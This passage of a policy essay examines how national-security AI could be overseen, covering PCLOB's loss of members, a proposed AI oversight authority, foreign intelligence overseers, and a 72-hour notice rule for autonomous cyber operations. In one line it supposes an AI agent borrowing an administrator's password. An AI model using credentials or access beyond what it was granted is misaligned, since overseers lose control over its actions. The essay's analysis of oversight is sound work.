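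In April 2026 the staff published a largely favourable report on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. They warned that the FBI might now be searching this material for information about Americans too rarely. Such searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Civil liberties advocates quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the report as the work of one member, not of the independent panel Congress had designed. Williams has also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law.

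The staff may be right about Section 702, but no member remained who could publish a dissent. The staff can still criticise an agency. Later in 2026 they reported that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did not meaningfully guide its spending. In late November 2026, PCLOB's *Events and Press* listed no reports or events about AI.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge declared their removal void in May 2025 (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). An appeals court suspended that ruling in July and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president. It overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the members of expert agencies from dismissal (Caputo's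 *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026)).

The board's case still appeared to be open in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the members. The members might argue that the board only gives advice. In December 2025, before *Slaughter*, an appeals panel had suggested that members of purely advisory agencies could still be protected from removal, according to the National Law Review. But the board's members must also show that Congress restricted their removal.

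### A board for national-security AI

Just Security's proposal, published while President Biden was in office, would have Congress either expand PCLOB or create a new authority to oversee all AI in national security systems, including weapons. The proposal addresses several of the board's practical weaknesses. PCLOB's members, apart from the chair, work part-time, and only one had ever served a full six years. At the end of 2023, the board had 25 staff, one of them a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had $214.9 million to oversee a single department.

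The new authority would have full-time members, some with expertise in machine learning, and could pay technical staff more than normal federal salaries. Congress would specify that the authority's right of access includes training data, test methods and models. A senior official in each agency would have to tell the authority about every existing or proposed AI system, so it would not depend on leaks or complaints.

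If this authority had existed when the Pentagon was planning the software that ranked a warehouse as a target, the Pentagon's official would have notified it. Its engineers could have asked for the test images and noticed that none showed buildings under snow. They could then have run the model on winter photographs and told the Pentagon how many more mistakes the model made. No other outside body has both the right and the staff to do this so early.

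However, the proposed mandate covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The authority could recommend ending a system if the need for it did not meaningfully outweigh the risks to those interests. A program that mistakes foreign food stores for rocket stores mainly threatens lives, and an agent that borrows an administrator's password may not violate anyone's rights. Congress would have to add safety, reliability and operator control to the mandate. Otherwise, the authority might spend most of its time on surveillance, as PCLOB has.

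The proposal also does not stop a president from dismissing members and leaving their seats empty, which is what disabled PCLOB. Full-time posts and six-year terms are of little use if a president can remove members in a day. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot prevent this in an executive-branch body, especially one with power to stop a programme.

Congress could instead place the authority in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. An oversight body there could therefore inspect a targeting program and publish its error rate, but almost certainly could not forbid the Pentagon to use the program. Judges are independent and can issue binding orders, but they are used to ruling on warrants, and it is doubtful that they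 could or should approve weapons.

An authority in the executive branch would at least need a plan for operating after it loses members. Congress could write PCLOB's sub-quorum policy into law and require agencies to keep notifying the staff while seats are vacant. It could also require agencies to preserve evidence. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for AI in civilian administration, which would record each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A similar dossier for each classified system would let new members resume inquiries that their predecessors had to abandon.

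Caputo also thinks overseers could use AI to examine large records and test the assumptions behind an agency's decision. That would particularly help a body with 25 staff. But PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports no plans to use the kinds of AI that federal policy covers, and defers any reconsideration until the board has a quorum.

### British, Canadian and Dutch overseers

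Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who leads a team of judges and inspectors under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. One of these judges must normally approve a minister's warrant to intercept messages or hack a device before it takes effect. A Technology Advisory Panel advises the commissioner on how new technology affects surveillance and privacy.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examines activities after they have taken place. It can follow an inquiry from one department to another, which suits AI systems that several agencies share.

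The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. When a minister permits a service to use a special power, the TIB rules on that permission before the service may act. The CTIVD reviews what the services then do.

| | Britain's commissioner | Canada's NSIRA | Dutch TIB | Dutch CTIVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 70 at its launch in 2017, including some 15 judges | Up to seven members, with a secretariat | Three members, at least two of them former judges | A small committee with its own investigators |
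| Access | Documents, staff and the agencies' systems | All information that departments hold, except cabinet secrets | The written request and the service's answers to questions | Direct access to the services' computer systems |
| Binding power | Judges can refuse warrants | None; it makes recommendations | Permission lapses if the TIB finds it unlawful | Mostly recommendations; since 2024 it can halt some cyber operations |
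| Armed forces | Only their use of surveillance powers and a few related activities | Their national-security and intelligence activities | The military intelligence service | The military intelligence service |
| AI | The advisory panel has published an aid for judging whether an AI tool's intrusion is proportionate | Canadian media reported in January 2026 that it was reviewing how agencies use and govern AI | Must approve some automated analysis of bulk data | Can inspect that analysis in use |

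The Dutch arrangement deals with a problem that the NSA's overseers failed to solve. The TIB can refuse a service permission to run software that picks suspects out of bulk communications records, but it judges the software largely from the service's description, which may be wrong, as the NSA's was. The CTIVD can inspect the system itself and check whether the description was true.

None of these bodies approves weapons or the software that recommends targets. They mostly assess whether an intrusion is lawful and proportionate, rather than how often a model is wrong. Their remits also leave out parts of the armed forces. In 2020 the newspaper NRC revealed that a Dutch army unit, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, had been collecting data about people in the Netherlands during the pandemic. The unit was not part of the military intelligence service, so the TIB and the CTIVD had no authority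 to oversee it.

The foreign bodies are good models for access and independence, but copying one of them would leave most of the Pentagon's AI unexamined. NSIRA can review more of the military than the other three can, but it has the least power to force a change.

### A 72-hour notice to legislatures

A different proposal relies on legislators. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber operations. The duty would apply to systems that can start offensive operations without a person approving each one in real time and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive AI would be exempt.

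The government would report to a committee with a legal right to classified material, such as the House or Senate intelligence committee. It would have to confirm that it had identified the responsible unit and commander and had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would also describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, without handing over the underlying intelligence. The committee could question the technical staff who reviewed the system in a closed session, and would publish a redacted summary.

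Suppose US Cyber Command authorises a program on 2 January to spread through an enemy's power network and wait. On 20 March the program cuts power to a radar station and, by mistake, to a hospital. Under the proposal, the committee would know about the program by 5 January and could ask how it would distinguish a radar station from a hospital.

Malik and colleagues argue that American law now requires only a quarterly briefing on military cyber operations, but notice within 48 hours of some lethal operations against named people. They overlook 10 U.S.C. 395, which requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. Their proposal would still change the timing, because the clock would start when someone authorises an operation rather than after it takes place. In the example, notice under the existing law might not reach Congress until 22 March.

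Few legislatures could legally receive the new notice. Malik and colleagues examined oversight committees in six democracies and found that the laws giving them access to secrets often bar them from examining particular operations. Australia's committee may not review any particular operation, past or planned. Britain's may examine an operation only if the committee and the prime minister are both satisfied that it is not part of an ongoing one, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. Only the American intelligence committees could receive the notice today, and only for operations run under intelligence law. Military operations are reported to the armed services committees.

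To check this reading, they had three instances of a language model score the same laws. The instances matched the paper's scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases, but all three agreed that the United States was the one clear "yes". Because the instances may share misunderstandings, their agreement is modest support for the reading.

Malik and colleagues base their solution on a Canadian law governing a committee of parliamentarians, a body separate from NSIRA. A minister can delay the committee's review of an ongoing activity if they find the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and let the review proceed once the activity ends. Malik and colleagues would add the 72-hour notice so that someone outside the government has a record from the start.

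The proposal would cover only cyber operations, not the Army's loitering munition or a program such as Maven. Congress could, however, apply the same deadline to the first use of either.

### Leaks, delay, divided command and capture

More overseers mean more people who could leak a secret. Malik and colleagues reply that the notice omits the underlying evidence and that committees already handle such material in closed sessions. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the list of targets may be what an enemy most wants to know. A permanent body has an advantage here, since a few cleared engineers could read the details and give legislators only their conclusions.

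Delay is a serious problem for any body that must approve an operation first. British law lets a minister issue an urgent warrant at once, but the warrant lapses unless a judge approves it within three working days. In 2024, after its intelligence services complained that prior approval was too rigid for fast-moving hackers, the Netherlands moved some checks on cyber operations from before the operation to during it. In exchange, the CTIVD, the Dutch oversight committee, gained the power to halt those operations. Under the 72-hour notice rule, an operation can begin immediately, but software that spreads by itself may do its damage before the notice is due.

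Commanders may also object that an outside body with a veto divides responsibility for a battle. If the body refuses a strike and soldiers die, it is unclear who should answer for their deaths. Caputo reads *Slaughter* partly as an attempt to make responsibility easier to trace by concentrating it in a president whom voters can remove. A body could avoid most of this problem by judging the software before deployment and leaving individual strikes to commanders, much as the Pentagon's senior review does for weapons.

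An executive could avoid giving the notice by never finding that a commander is responsible for the system, because the duty in its basic form depends on the government's own finding. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose tying the duty to the authorisation instead. Officials could still describe an offensive program as defensive, and the proposal offers no independent check on that label.

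Capture, where overseers come to share the outlook of the agency they oversee, is harder to prevent through legal drafting. Many people who understand both AI and classified work will have come from the agencies or their suppliers, and may hope to return. Malik and colleagues rely on questioning the technical reviewers in person, because keeping a false story consistent through several interviews is harder than writing a false summary. They concede that nobody has directly tested this in a classified setting, and that legislators tend to neglect such laborious work.

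Interviews are also poor at catching honest mistakes, such as the ones NSA staff made about the alert list. Direct access to the system, which the CTIVD has, is a better safeguard. It also gives some protection against capture, because an inspector who has become friendly with an agency's managers will still see when their account doesn't match the software's logs.
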